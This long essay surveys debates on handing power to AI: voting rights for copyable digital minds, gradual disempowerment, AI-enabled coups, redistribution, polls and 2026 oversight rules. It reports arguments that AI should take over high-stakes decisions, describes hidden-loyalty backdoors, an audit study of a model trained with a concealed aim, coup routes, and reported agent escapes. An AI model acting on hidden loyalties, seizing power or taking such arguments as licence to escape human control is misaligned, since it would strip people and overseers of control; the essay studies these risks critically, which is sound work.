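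In the second version, an AI runs for president. Alexander asks readers to imagine a perfectly aligned candidate that can't lie, wants nothing for itself and agrees with them more than any human candidate does. If they wouldn't vote for it, he asks what they object to besides its being made of silicon. A later version gives each citizen an AI delegate that votes and negotiates for her but that she can still overrule. The central suggestion of the fifth version, called "God", is to make sure that a godlike AI is fully aligned and then ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". Teslo (2026) quotes this suggestion in *Handing over humanity* and reads Alexander as favouring this version.

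The five versions differ greatly in whether people can dismiss the ruler. Voters can replace an AI president at the next election, assuming it doesn't use its powers of persuasion to determine the result, but they can't vote out the AI in the fifth version. Both can act quickly enough, and both are supposed to serve human preferences, though in the fifth version the AI decides what those preferences are.

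Bentham's Bulldog argues, more radically, that people should want AI systems to make most high-stakes decisions because the systems could be wiser, kinder and faster than people. The systems should also reflect on morality and change their values when they find good reasons, because copying present human values could make present mistakes permanent. Every past society made terrible moral errors, so it would be surprising if ours hadn't. Before a handoff, people should have strong evidence that the systems aren't scheming, have coherent preferences and are good at philosophy. The systems should also have run something less important first, such as a company.

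This argument depends mostly on a guess about how much different futures are worth. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a future shaped by a compromise between moral views would have less than 10% of the value of the best possible future, and that a future nobody steered would have less than 10% of that. The unsteered future, which he expects if people stay in charge, would then be worth less than 1% of the best one. A handoff would be worthwhile even if it had only a 1% chance of producing the best future and otherwise produced nothing of value. If the human-run future were half as good as the best one, the handoff would need better than even odds. Possible futures that are worse than nothing complicate both calculations. No one has a reliable way to estimate these figures, and a reader who thinks an ordinary, free, prosperous future is worth a great deal has little reason to favor the handoff.

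Bentham's Bulldog says a human veto would be like letting an amateur veto Magnus Carlsen's chess moves, which would only make him play worse. The comparison holds when everyone agrees on the goal, as chess players do about winning, but residents who argue about flooding a valley often want different things. Better judgement doesn't settle whose wishes should prevail, unless a moral fact settles it and the AI can find that fact.

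Teslo's main objection is that most of humanity hasn't agreed to any of this. She moved to San Francisco in the autumn of 2026 and was struck by how calmly people there discussed ceding control to a benevolent AI. She finds it hard to see what democracy would mean if people no longer decided the world's direction, and doubts anyone could establish that such an AI was benevolent. She also asks how people would remain useful to one another. The most concrete account of handover she found is in *AI 2040*, which Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) presents as a wish list and not a forecast.

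Alexander could reply that if 60% of voters elect the AI president in a fair election, they have exercised self-determination, and forbidding the choice would restrict it. Bentham's Bulldog adds that people already hand decisions to elected representatives and don't let children vote. Teslo's side can reasonably answer that voters can remove their representatives and that children grow up and get the vote. A permanent handover would also bind people who are not yet born and never agreed to it. Voters' consent therefore seems to justify a handover only if each generation can revoke it.

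Some critics think the question of consent arises much earlier. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* argues that a legitimate democratic process would begin by asking people whether to build such systems at all, and that companies have so far asked only how people would adjust them.

The argument became a public dispute in November 2026. Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI* describes an Axios report, based on unnamed sources, that some of Anthropic's staff think people will and should safely hand over authority to AI. Anthropic disputed the report, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the idea that he favours a handover absurd. According to NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he wrote that the case against autocracy "applies word for word against governance by AI". Even if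 autocrats made faster and better decisions, he argued, people shouldn't give up legitimacy and self-determination to get them. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it reasonable to infer support for handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. He also repeats an estimate by Teslo that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handover, but this is one person's impression of a community she had recently joined, so it is weak evidence of how common the view is.

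Opposing handover is easier than describing an alternative. *Being Against Handoverism*, by the blogger thezvi, contends that every alternative to handover is either worse or unstable, except not building superintelligent systems. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, wants people to stay in control by using AI monitoring, with aligned systems always staying ahead of misaligned ones. As thezvi points out, this requires a limit on how fast AI improves, and Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one. If thezvi is right, people who reject both handover and a ban still need to explain how the people formally in charge would keep actual control.

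### Votes for minds that can be copied

The artificial controllers discussed so far hold power because they are capable, but they might also acquire it as citizens. Bentham's Bulldog suggests giving economic and political rights to digital minds, meaning AI systems or emulations whose welfare matters morally. These minds could become so numerous that they would eventually make nearly all decisions. On this view, that outcome would follow from ordinary liberal principles, and people could prevent it only by denying the vote to most existing minds. Whether any AI system has welfare that matters is an open question, but the problem arises even if only emulations do.

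Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021) that such minds could multiply far faster than people. Rules such as one person, one vote suit a population that takes decades to double. If a single emulation in a region with two million voters copied itself, and each copy did the same, the emulations would outnumber the voters after 21 rounds. At one round an hour, this would take less than a day.

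People could also buy votes by paying to run more artificial voters. If the hardware to match one human brain costs about $15,000, as in Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate, then two million extra voters would cost $30 billion. If the law ignores how fast a voter thinks, a thousand copies could share one machine, each running at a thousandth of human speed, cutting the cost to about $30 million plus storage. Each copy would get the equivalent of roughly nine hours of human thought a year, enough to vote.

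The region could make copies share their original's vote. Copying would then give nobody extra power, which seems fair on the day after the copying. But after 20 years, the copies may have different jobs, friends and opinions, and each would still have only a two-millionth of a vote. Parents don't have to split their votes with their children. A waiting period, such as the 18 years for a human child, would stop anyone from flooding the next election with copies, but not an election 18 years later.

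Limiting the number of copies would protect the value of each vote, but it would restrict digital minds' freedom to reproduce, which people would not accept losing themselves. Alternatively, people and digital minds could elect separate chambers that must both approve new laws, so that neither group could outvote the other. But two million people would have as much say as two billion digital minds, and either group could block changes that the other badly needed.

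Digital minds might instead have legal protection without a vote. Courts could forbid people to torture or delete them, just as they protect children, who can't vote. Bentham's Bulldog would probably point out that societies have often neglected groups without political power, and argue that the number of digital minds could make such neglect far worse than anything in the past.

Shulman and Bostrom look for arrangements in which humans and digital minds both do well. One that they consider gives digital minds 99.99% of all resources and people 0.01%. If the economy grew 10,000-fold, the human share would be as large as the whole economy is now. Both sides could do very well under this arrangement, but people would need some way to enforce it against an electorate they no longer controlled. The region would therefore have to settle its voting rules before the first large wave of copying,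 because afterwards the copies could vote to change them.

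## Would competition remove human control even if every system obeyed?

People might lose control even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked, because owners compete and those who keep people in charge might fall behind. This could lead to gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence because economies, states and cultures stop needing them, without any revolt by AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case that this would happen, based mostly on history and economic reasoning, with few measurements.

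### Institutions that stop needing people

The argument starts from the claim that large institutions serve people fairly well mainly because they depend on people. People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company, but much more of their influence is a by-product of working and spending. A café sells coffee because its customers have money, and most customers have money because somebody needs their work. In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending, and about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century.

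If AI systems did the work more cheaply than people, most people would lose their wages and much of their influence over what the economy produces. This could happen even if no firm wanted it, because a firm whose managers review every investment would lose business to one whose system decides in seconds. Firms can also copy a system at once, while a person needs years of training, and employing people brings payroll taxes and safety rules that don't apply to machines. Once students expect machines to take over a profession, fewer of them train for it, which makes replacing people even easier.

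Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich or get richer but direct a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to afford necessities.

The argument about culture is similar. Ideas used to depend on people to survive, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems write, select and pass on most of what people read and watch, a harmful idea could outlast the people it harms. A small precedent began in 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot started producing a moody, sometimes hostile character that called itself Sydney. Users wrote about it, their posts became training data, and a few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in another company's model. Sydney did little damage, but it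 spread partly because machines reproduce it easily.

Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and would have less reason to look after them if machines filled those roles. Politicians might also ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law means. Elections would continue, but citizens might need an AI system to understand what their representatives had voted for.

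People could try to use one institution to fix another. In the energy example, if residents lost their wages, the region's government could tax the machines' owners and pay everyone an allowance. The residents could then buy food, but they would depend on a government that no longer needed them. Giving voters more power over the government would help, but whatever shapes voters' opinions, including AI-written media, would then have more influence over the government. Companies could also spend their profits on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco firms did for decades. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that losses of human control in the economy, culture and the state would reinforce one another.

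### From lost wages to lost ownership

There is historical evidence that governments treat people better when they need them. But the argument also assumes that machines will replace people at nearly everything, and the weak-link models suggest that this could take decades. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment also assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Mass unemployment might interrupt that progress, for example if angry voters shut down data centres.

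The weakest step in the argument is the one from losing wages to losing wealth. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, points out that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. Competition doesn't obviously change this. An owner can tell her system to make as much money as possible and never check on it, which doesn't slow the system down, and she still owns the money. If AI systems did earn wages, governments could tax them heavily. People with money would also decide which books and films sell, even if machines made them all.

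The owner in this reply has given up control over means but keeps control over ends, as long as she can still decide what the money is for. Kulveit and colleagues make a good case that competition would erode control over means, but a weaker one that it would erode control over ends.

The reply also applies only to people who own capital. Those with neither capital nor a job would lose most of their economic influence, and the notes accept that wealth and power could become extremely concentrated. But their author finds it hard to see how the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies would lose control, since truthful AI advisers could warn them. The author guesses that everybody losing power despite successful alignment is a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. The AI researcher Andrew Critch, whom Kulveit and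 colleagues quote, personally estimates a 50% chance that people will gradually hand control to AI in a way that ends in extinction.

### Obedient systems can compete too

In a thought experiment from the online debate about the paper, two groups of people, A and B, each control an AI system. Group A tells its system to make the group as powerful as possible by the end of the week. Group B gives the same order but requires that its people stay in charge. If only the more powerful group survives, A seems likely to win, and its people may have given up control in the process.

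A sceptic replied that B's condition need not slow it down. If B's system is aligned, it can seek power in all the ways that A's does and let its people decide how to use what it gains. The sceptic then imagined two companies, with B's lead over A equally likely to be anything from minus three months to plus three months. If alignment is already solved, B wins almost half the time. If B has to stop for a month to work on alignment, it stays ahead only if its lead was more than a month, a one-in-three chance. If that month's work succeeds half the time, B wins with its people in control only one time in six. On this view, unsolved alignment would seriously handicap B, but keeping people in charge of an aligned system would not.

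Paul Christiano calls the general version of this idea the strategy-stealing assumption. Under this assumption, people with aligned systems could use any strategy that an equally capable unaligned system could use to gain lasting influence, so they should keep roughly their initial share of influence.

Christiano also considers how the assumption could fail. A commenter in a forum discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* quotes his point that people care about many things besides long-term influence. If unaligned AI has 1% of the world's resources and spends all of it on gaining influence, while people spend only a tenth of their 99%, the AI ends up with about 1/(1 + 9.9), or 9%, of the influence. It might also expand more ruthlessly. People can't easily copy a strategy that poisons the air, for instance, because they have to breathe it. Christiano thinks that caring more about the future would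 give AI a one-time advantage, and that the majority might recover some of the loss by taxing savers. The commenter applies the same reasoning to people who ignore their AI advisers. If only 1% of people listened, human influence might fall a hundredfold, but those who listened could still keep up.

Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper, accepts part of this. He credits Ryan Greenblatt and others with the point that AI agents aligned with a person or organisation would eventually start working on the problem for that party. But in a comment on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a co-author says that even fully aligned personal representatives won't necessarily solve collective action problems in people's favour.

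For example, suppose ten firms share a river. Each can earn an extra $10 million by using more river water for cooling, but this warms the river, which costs each of the ten firms $2 million. Any firm that does this gains $8 million, whatever the others do. If all ten do it, each earns $10 million, loses $20 million and ends up $10 million worse off. Ten obedient systems, each maximising its owner's profit, would produce this result unless the owners agreed on a limit. The systems might help them negotiate one. A few large companies or governments that deal with each other repeatedly have a better chance of keeping to a limit than thousands of small firms would.

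### One-off costs and lasting costs

Much of the disagreement is about whether maintaining human control uses up resources once or slows growth permanently. Suppose the human-controlled part of the economy starts with 90% of all resources, and rivals who have dropped human control have the other 10%. If maintaining control uses up 1% of the human-controlled resources once, and both sides then grow at the same rate, the human share falls from 90% to 89.9% and stays there. Even a one-off loss of half the human-controlled resources would leave people with 82% of the total.

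A permanent difference in growth has a much larger effect. After t years, the controlled share is

1/(1 + (1/9) × ((1 + r)/(1 + c))^t)

where c is the yearly growth rate of the controlled sector and r is that of its rivals.

| Growth under control | Rivals' growth | Controlled share after 10 years | Years until it falls to half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29% | 30% | 89% | 285 |
| 25% | 30% | 86% | 56 |
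| 15% | 30% | 73% | 18 |
| 20% | 100% | 5% | 4 |

Limits on energy and land would probably end such fast growth within 56 years. If growth stopped when the whole economy was 1,000 times its present size, the sector growing at 25% would still have nearly three-quarters of all resources. The sector growing at 20% while its competitor grew at 100% would have about 1%. People could therefore accept a modest growth penalty for some decades, but not a large one. The growth rates here are invented, and the calculation assumes that neither side takes the other's resources by force. In a war, people could lose everything because of a small disadvantage.

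Some delays from human control recur, even though they look one-off. If developers need a month to align a system and only have to do it once, people fall behind once. If every year's new systems need another month, a sector that would have grown 30% a year grows only about 27%, and takes about 100 years to fall to half. Requiring people to approve every step would be far worse, because it would eventually cap output.

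Supporting people also takes resources. One participant in the debate put the cost of feeding everyone at about 1% of world output, which would become trivial in a much larger economy. Another objected that living as comfortably as people do now would take nearly all of today's output, though this share would also fall as the economy grew. People's ability to compete depends on whether their consumption grows along with the economy. Suppose people start with 90% of all resources and growth is proportional to reinvestment. Their rivals reinvest everything and grow 30% a year, while people at first consume half of what they could reinvest. If people's consumption never rises, it becomes negligible relative to their resources, and their share falls towards 82% but no lower. If they go on consuming half, their resources grow only 15% a year and fall below half of the total after 18 years. Staying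 in control could therefore require people to let their living standards rise more slowly than the economy, which would be a real sacrifice but would not return them to poverty.

Human owners have lost influence in this way before. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who were rich and powerful when the industrial revolution began but lost out to entrepreneurs. Owning most of an economy at the start doesn't guarantee influence later if other people own the parts that grow fastest. People who own fast-growing AI companies would be better placed than the aristocrats, as long as keeping control doesn't slow those companies down.

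### Can rivalry protect people?

In Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?*, the economist Tyler Cowen expects competition between AI systems to protect people. He asks when humans were ever in control. An individual has almost no bargaining power if society unites against her, he argues, but societies rarely unite against anyone except extreme criminals. Cowen sees no real argument that enough AI systems would collude against people, and he thinks Chinese and American systems are unlikely to cooperate much. He considers permanent checks and balances far more likely than collusion.

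This is a good reason to doubt that AI systems would jointly seize people's property. It is a weaker reply to Kulveit and colleagues, whose argument doesn't need collusion. Power looms ruined handloom weavers without any conspiracy among mill owners, whose rivalry made the price of cloth fall faster. Competing AI-run firms could similarly bid up the price of land.

Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, asks what would restrain a superintelligent system that cares nothing for people and wants their resources. This is a harder test than a world of obedient systems. In his example, the system makes paperclips and needs zinc, which people own. He takes away people's advantages one at a time:

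| People's position | What restrains the system | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| They can punish theft | Fines, or cuts to its electricity and computing power | It buys the zinc |
| They can't punish it but can move to a rival's territory | Fear of losing future zinc | It takes part of the zinc |
| They have no means of escape | Its interest in their future output | It taxes them |
| It has only one chance to take anything | They produce only enough to live on | It pays in advance or ignores them |

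In the second and third cases, the system holds back if

δ × (S − s) ≥ S − T

where S is what it gains in the first year by taking everything, s is what it gains in each later year after doing so, and T is what it gains every year by taking only part. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, measures its patience. If S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10, it holds back when δ is at least 2/3, meaning that it values next year's zinc at least two-thirds as much as this year's. Thompson expects a digital system with no natural lifespan to be patient enough.

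He warns that making AI systems short-sighted to keep them safe could therefore backfire. This is in tension with Nayebi's guarantee of corrigibility over many decisions, which holds only for very impatient systems. Such a system would take everything in the zinc example, though a round in Nayebi's model needn't last a year.

Thompson says that people become worse off from each case to the next. His payoffs mostly fit this order, but in the last case a sufficiently patient system pays for its zinc and people receive their best possible payoff. In the third case, even a patient system leaves people without control. They survive, but they have no choices left that affect the outcome, and Thompson compares the system to a rational autocrat or slave-owner.

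These results also depend on people's work remaining valuable. Thompson argues that it would, because even if a superintelligent system were better at producing zinc, it could leave the job to people and use its own time for something harder. But suppose it could seize the mine and run it with cheap machines, earning 50 a year instead of 10. Holding back would then require δ to be at least 60/50, which is impossible because δ can't exceed 1. In general, no amount of patience helps once s is at least as large as T. The gradual disempowerment argument starts from machines replacing people at nearly everything, so Thompson's model offers the least protection in the situation that Kulveit and colleagues fear. He does consider a self-sufficient system with no interest in people's resources, and suggests that people could pay it to pollute less, but it is unclear what they could offer it.

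### Would people notice in time?

If disempowerment is slow, people could respond as the damage appears. According to the rough notes, society would understand the problem better by then and have capable AI systems to help, and the incentive to act would grow as more people lost influence.

But gradual improvements in AI can displace people suddenly. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) presents a formal model of how firms combine people and machines. In the model, the human share of work can fall smoothly as AI improves if firms employ a mixture, but if some firms use only people and others only machines, a small improvement in AI can wipe out the human-only firms. Suppose human-only firms make a product for $100, and machine-only firms make it for $130 but their costs fall 10% a year. Those costs would be $117 after one year, $105 after two and $95 after three. Employment figures would not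 change for the first two years, but in the third the human-only firms would lose their customers. The model covers production and jobs, so it doesn't show that people would also lose ownership.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in people's real use of language models, argues that people will probably compete with human-AI teams before they compete with autonomous AI. If such teams outperform people working alone but their work reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from what people want even while every team has a human member. The study's data on how people use AI don't establish this hypothesis about the economy.

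People might also prefer not to know. The rough notes contain an attempt at a more convincing version of the argument, set in a world with about 20 leading AI companies and hundreds of smaller firms that adapt their models. Customers prefer systems that flatter them and play down long-term risks, so companies sell more of those. People who profit from careless use of AI adopt beliefs that justify it, and those who insist on truthful systems become a shrinking minority. The AI systems in this story don't seek power, but they don't fully serve people's interests either. The story is therefore weaker evidence about a world of fully aligned systems, unless serving a customer's present preference for flattery counts as alignment. The partial misalignment also might not last, according to the notes, because millions of AI systems could be working on alignment in the meantime.

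Kulveit and colleagues want governments to track AI's share of national income, the fraction of major business decisions that AI systems make, and how hard laws are for people to understand. They also propose legal limits on AI's role, but expect these to be mostly stopgaps, because the more a limit costs, the more a firm or country gains by evading it. Detecting a loss of influence matters most while people can still reverse it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic means of restoring it, and notes that dependence on AI need not cause either condition. The region's residents could let machines run every power station and still be able to regain control, as long as they owned the stations, could enforce that ownership, and had some way to keep the power on if they dismissed the operator.

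## Would control be democratic?

Residents who own their region's power stations can dismiss the operator only if somebody enforces their ownership, and whoever enforces it also has power over the residents. An energy system that takes orders from one minister is under human control, because she can set and revise its goals and switch it off. But if she tells it to cut off a town that voted against her, it will, and better alignment only makes it carry out the order more reliably.

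Control is democratic if the institutions exercising it answer equally to everyone affected. One can test this by asking who may inspect the system, who may stop it and who can remove the people in charge. Control by a minister fails all three tests unless residents have auditors she didn't choose, a court that can overrule her and an election she can lose. These safeguards protect residents only if other people will carry out decisions she dislikes.

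### Why rulers have needed people

Dean Ball argues in a September 2026 essay that political power has always rested on labour. Ball leads OpenAI's Strategic Futures team but writes that the views are his own. Soldiers, officials and taxpayers can all refuse to cooperate, so a ruler has to offer them something. If autonomous weapons replace the soldiers, software replaces the officials and data centres produce the taxable income, the ruler no longer has to offer them anything. Ball thinks people could lose their power this way even if they kept voting.

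Suppose an unlawful order succeeds only if all 20 officers obey it, and each has an independent 80% chance of obeying. The order then succeeds about 1% of the time. If obedient machines replace 15 of the officers, it succeeds about 33% of the time, and if they replace all 20, it always succeeds.

Officers watch what their colleagues do, and a coup can succeed even if a few refuse to join. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 attempted coups between 1950 and 2010, and about half succeeded. So the need for soldiers' consent is a weak barrier once a coup is under way. It may matter more beforehand, since the count leaves out plots abandoned for lack of willing soldiers.

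An earlier essay, *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, argues that labour-replacing AI would also make those who already hold power harder to dislodge. Unlike gradual disempowerment, which is driven by competition, Ball's mechanism works even for a ruler with no competitors.

He doesn't conclude that everyone should have unrestricted AI. He thinks a world would be badly balanced if any malicious individual could easily harm thousands of people, or if one company or a few controlled the economy. He wants power to check power, as the American founders did, and would give up some growth and some security to preserve individual autonomy. He also wants every high-stakes action by an AI system to be traceable to a responsible person or organisation. He leaves to later work the institutions that would enforce these principles on companies, including his own employer.

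### What oil states suggest

Some governments already live on revenue that few of their people help to produce. In theory, a government with enough oil money doesn't have to tax its people, so it doesn't have to bargain with them. It can also buy support with public jobs and spend more on its police. *The Intelligence Curse* applies the experience of these governments to AI.

There is evidence for this, but it is disputed. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross examined 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for differences in income. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo instead followed individual countries over time, in some cases from 1800. They found no general tendency for countries to become more authoritarian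 as they came to rely more on resources.

*The Big Oil Change* (Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross, 2014) offers a partial reconciliation. Foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil until governments took over the industry, mostly in the 1970s, and oil seemed to help autocracies survive only after that. If they are right, the harm comes from rulers collecting the revenue, not from the resource itself. It would then matter a great deal whether the profits from AI went to a government, a few companies or the public.

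Norway and Botswana are clear exceptions. Norway had a long-established parliament when it found oil in 1969, and it still taxes its citizens heavily. Prospectors found diamonds in Botswana the year after independence, yet the country has held regular elections, and in 2024 voters removed a party that had governed for 58 years. Institutions can evidently survive resource wealth, whether people build them before it arrives or alongside it.

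But oil removes only a government's need for taxpayers. Botswana's government still needed soldiers and officials, who accepted the result of the 2024 election. No government has ever been able to do without taxpayers, soldiers and officials all at once, so these exceptions are less reassuring about AI than they first appear.

### How a small group could seize power

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar ask how someone might exploit this on purpose. Their paper on AI-enabled coups, which Davidson discusses in an interview with Filan (2025), in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, describes three main dangers:

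- **Systems loyal to one person.** A head of state or company replaces staff with AI systems that obey him personally. Each replacement might be legal and save money.
- **Hidden loyalties.** Someone with access to a system's training makes it secretly serve him. It behaves normally in tests, and ministries and armies that buy it don't know whose orders it will finally follow. If it helps to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on.
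- **Exclusive access.** A few people have systems for planning, persuasion or weapons design that are far better than anyone else's, even if only for a short time.

Fast progress makes exclusive access more dangerous. If AI compressed a century of research into a decade, a three-month lead would equal about two and a half years of progress at the ordinary rate.

Davidson and his colleagues propose that systems refuse to help with unlawful seizures of power, and that systems used by government obey the law rather than an individual, to guard against personal loyalty. They propose independent audits and tight security around training, including against senior insiders, to guard against hidden loyalties. To prevent exclusive access, they propose that developers disclose what their systems can do and share the most powerful ones with several independent bodies, so that a legislature or a court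 could use them, not only a president.

One experiment suggests how much such audits depend on access. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth failed, and it was the only team that could question the model but not examine its internals or training data. An auditor with only a customer's access is clearly at a disadvantage, though this was a small test with one planted aim, and a superintelligent system might hide a loyalty much better.

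The rest of the argument is reasoning about scenarios, and some readers have disputed how it relates to the danger from misaligned AI. One commenter on *AI-enabled coups* points out that if a person used AI to take over a country and the systems then handed him the power, that would be some evidence that alignment worked. The commenter also thinks such an attempt would make an AI takeover much easier, because the person would have to trust the systems to seize power when he couldn't easily use people to control them. The public would lose control whether he or the AI took power, but a would-be dictator who understood the risk would have a selfish reason to hold back.

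### Voters who are shut out of a boom

Where elections still work, the public might use its power to stop growth. Free Systems' *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, by the political economist Andrew Hall, considers what would happen if jobs disappeared while the economy boomed. Hall expects voters to be furious at being shut out while the rich get much richer, unlike in an ordinary recession, when the rich lose money too. Voters might demand bans on AI in some industries, a requirement that workers consent to automation, and far heavier taxes than AI companies have suggested.

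He predicts that a real backlash will begin if unemployment rises by at least two percentage points and people blame AI. He admits that the threshold is arbitrary. It is based on estimates, mostly from downturns in which output also fell, that the party in power loses about one point of the vote for each extra point of unemployment. The party could also lose votes among people who haven't lost their jobs, because people judge the economy partly by what happens to their neighbours and friends.

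People might vote against a boom even if it could pay for everything they had lost. Suppose output rises from 100 to 130 in a year while the share that goes to wages drops from 60% to 30%. Wages fall from 60 to 39, and owners' income rises from 40 to 91. The owners could restore the workers' income with 21, about two-fifths of their gain. If they don't, workers have good reason to vote against the machines. After ten years of 30% growth, output would be about 1,380, and even a wage share of 5% would be worth 69, more than workers earned at the start. The most dangerous years in this invented economy therefore come early. But by then owners, who started with a third less than workers, would receive 19 times as much, so workers might not be satisfied with getting their old incomes back.

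Mass unemployment may not happen. Hall cites economists who expect American unemployment to be only about 6% in 2030, even with rapid progress in AI. In *The Cybernation Revolution*, he warns about predictions of mass unemployment by recalling a 1964 memorandum, whose prominent American signatories feared that computers would break the link between work and income. Unemployment was lower at the end of that decade.

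Hall also seems to have been partly wrong about what would provoke people. When he wrote in May 2026, he knew of no populist bill on the scale of the disruption that company leaders predicted. By September, Senator Sanders and Representative Casar had proposed a ban on superintelligence, and the public argument was at least as much about safety as about jobs.

OpenAI and Anthropic have suggested shorter working weeks, public wealth funds and new taxes on AI. Hall thinks such offers will fail, because lasting social contracts come from groups with enough power to demand them. He proposes that companies publish data on job losses and design commitments now that would take effect only if measured unemployment passed a threshold. One such commitment would be a promise to share profits with people who have lost their jobs.

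This advice fits poorly with Ball's argument. If people win concessions because others need their work, they will have less bargaining power once the jobs have gone. Waiting for the affected groups to organise could leave them with little leverage except their votes. An automatic trigger would help, but only if courts and police still enforced it against whoever then owned the machines. It would be safer to write it into law while strikes still work.

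### Sharing income or sharing ownership

In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) classify the main proposals for universal redistribution. They warn that inequality could rise sharply even if many well-paid jobs remained, because more income would go to capital.

Two schemes that pay residents the same amount can divide control very differently. If the region taxes the machines' owners and pays residents an allowance, the owners still decide what the machines do, and the government decides whether to keep paying. If a public fund owns the machines, the government decides both, and public ownership protects residents only as long as they can replace the government.

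Alaska's yearly dividend shows that voters can have some control over a public payment without having a right to it that a court would enforce. The state has paid the dividend to its residents since 1982 from a fund built on oil money. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of it, and the state's highest court ruled the following year that he was entitled to. In 2018 voters elected a successor who had promised larger payments.

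Giving each resident shares would make the income harder for a government to take away. But shares without voting rights would give residents money and no control. Residents could also sell their shares. If a tenth of the remaining holders sold each year, only 35% of the original holders would still own theirs after ten years. A ban on sales would keep ownership broad, but it would override the choices of residents who would rather have the cash.

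In Mint, the economist Kaushik Basu proposes a special tax on the largest fortunes, with the proceeds going to people on low incomes. He thinks a few very rich people using AI to end democracy is a more realistic danger than AI agents turning on their creators. Suppose a group owns half of all wealth, the tax takes 5% of its holdings a year, and the recipients invest the proceeds and earn the same return as the group. The group's share would fall to a quarter in about 13 and a half years. But if total wealth grew by 30% a year, the group's fortune would by then be about 17 times its original size.

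Such a tax would slowly weaken owners relative to everyone else, but it wouldn't weaken a president or general who commanded the systems without owning them. It would also work only if the government were still strong enough to collect it.

### What the public says it wants

American polls in the autumn of 2026 found broad support for human control. In an October survey by the Associated Press and NORC, 64% of adults said that AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Most said the same about economic growth.

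Other questions produced less agreement. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that just over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent systems. In September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not to stop it. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* describes an ABC, Washington Post and Ipsos poll in which 62% saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI, and 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. About two-thirds opposed new data centres, yet half said that AI was good for them personally.

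These polls don't show how much growth people would give up for control, because no question offered a trade-off between them. The phrase "human control" also didn't specify which humans. Respondents to the AP-NORC poll wanted the government to guarantee human control, but 67% disapproved of the president's handling of AI, and few thought either party had an advantage on the issue. People may also hold a view without voting on it. In a spring Fox News poll that Hall cites, at most 1% volunteered AI as the country's most important issue.

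### Who can inspect, stop and dismiss

In 2026, public bodies and companies made several new arrangements for overseeing present-day AI systems, though some of the arrangements have names that suggest more advanced ones. An executive order of 29 September told American officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains.

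| Arrangement | Who can inspect | Who can stop a system | Whom voters can remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | The Commission, within the EU market | The Commission, indirectly |
| Illinois audit law | Auditors | Nobody, through an audit alone | State legislators and the governor |
| White House accord | Company teams and auditors that companies hire | The companies | Nobody at the companies |
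| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders whom a company admits | The company | Nobody at the company |
| US–China dialogue | Nobody | Nobody | The US president but not China's |

The European Union has the strongest powers of the five. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Voters elect the European Parliament, which can dismiss the whole Commission by a two-thirds vote, but Americans affected by the same systems have no say in this.

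The first test of these powers followed the summer's hacking incidents involving agents from OpenAI and Anthropic. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was looking into them. Constantin (2026) notes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute how far the law reaches, because the agents were still in testing. A Commission official told Punto Informatico, in *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, that the rules don't apply during tests but do once a model gets out and affects the EU market. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, from early December, cites unnamed people who expect formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission said it had only asked for information.

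Under the official's interpretation, a company could use a superintelligent system internally for months, perhaps to design its successor, before the EU had the power to intervene. Exclusive access would also be most dangerous during this period.

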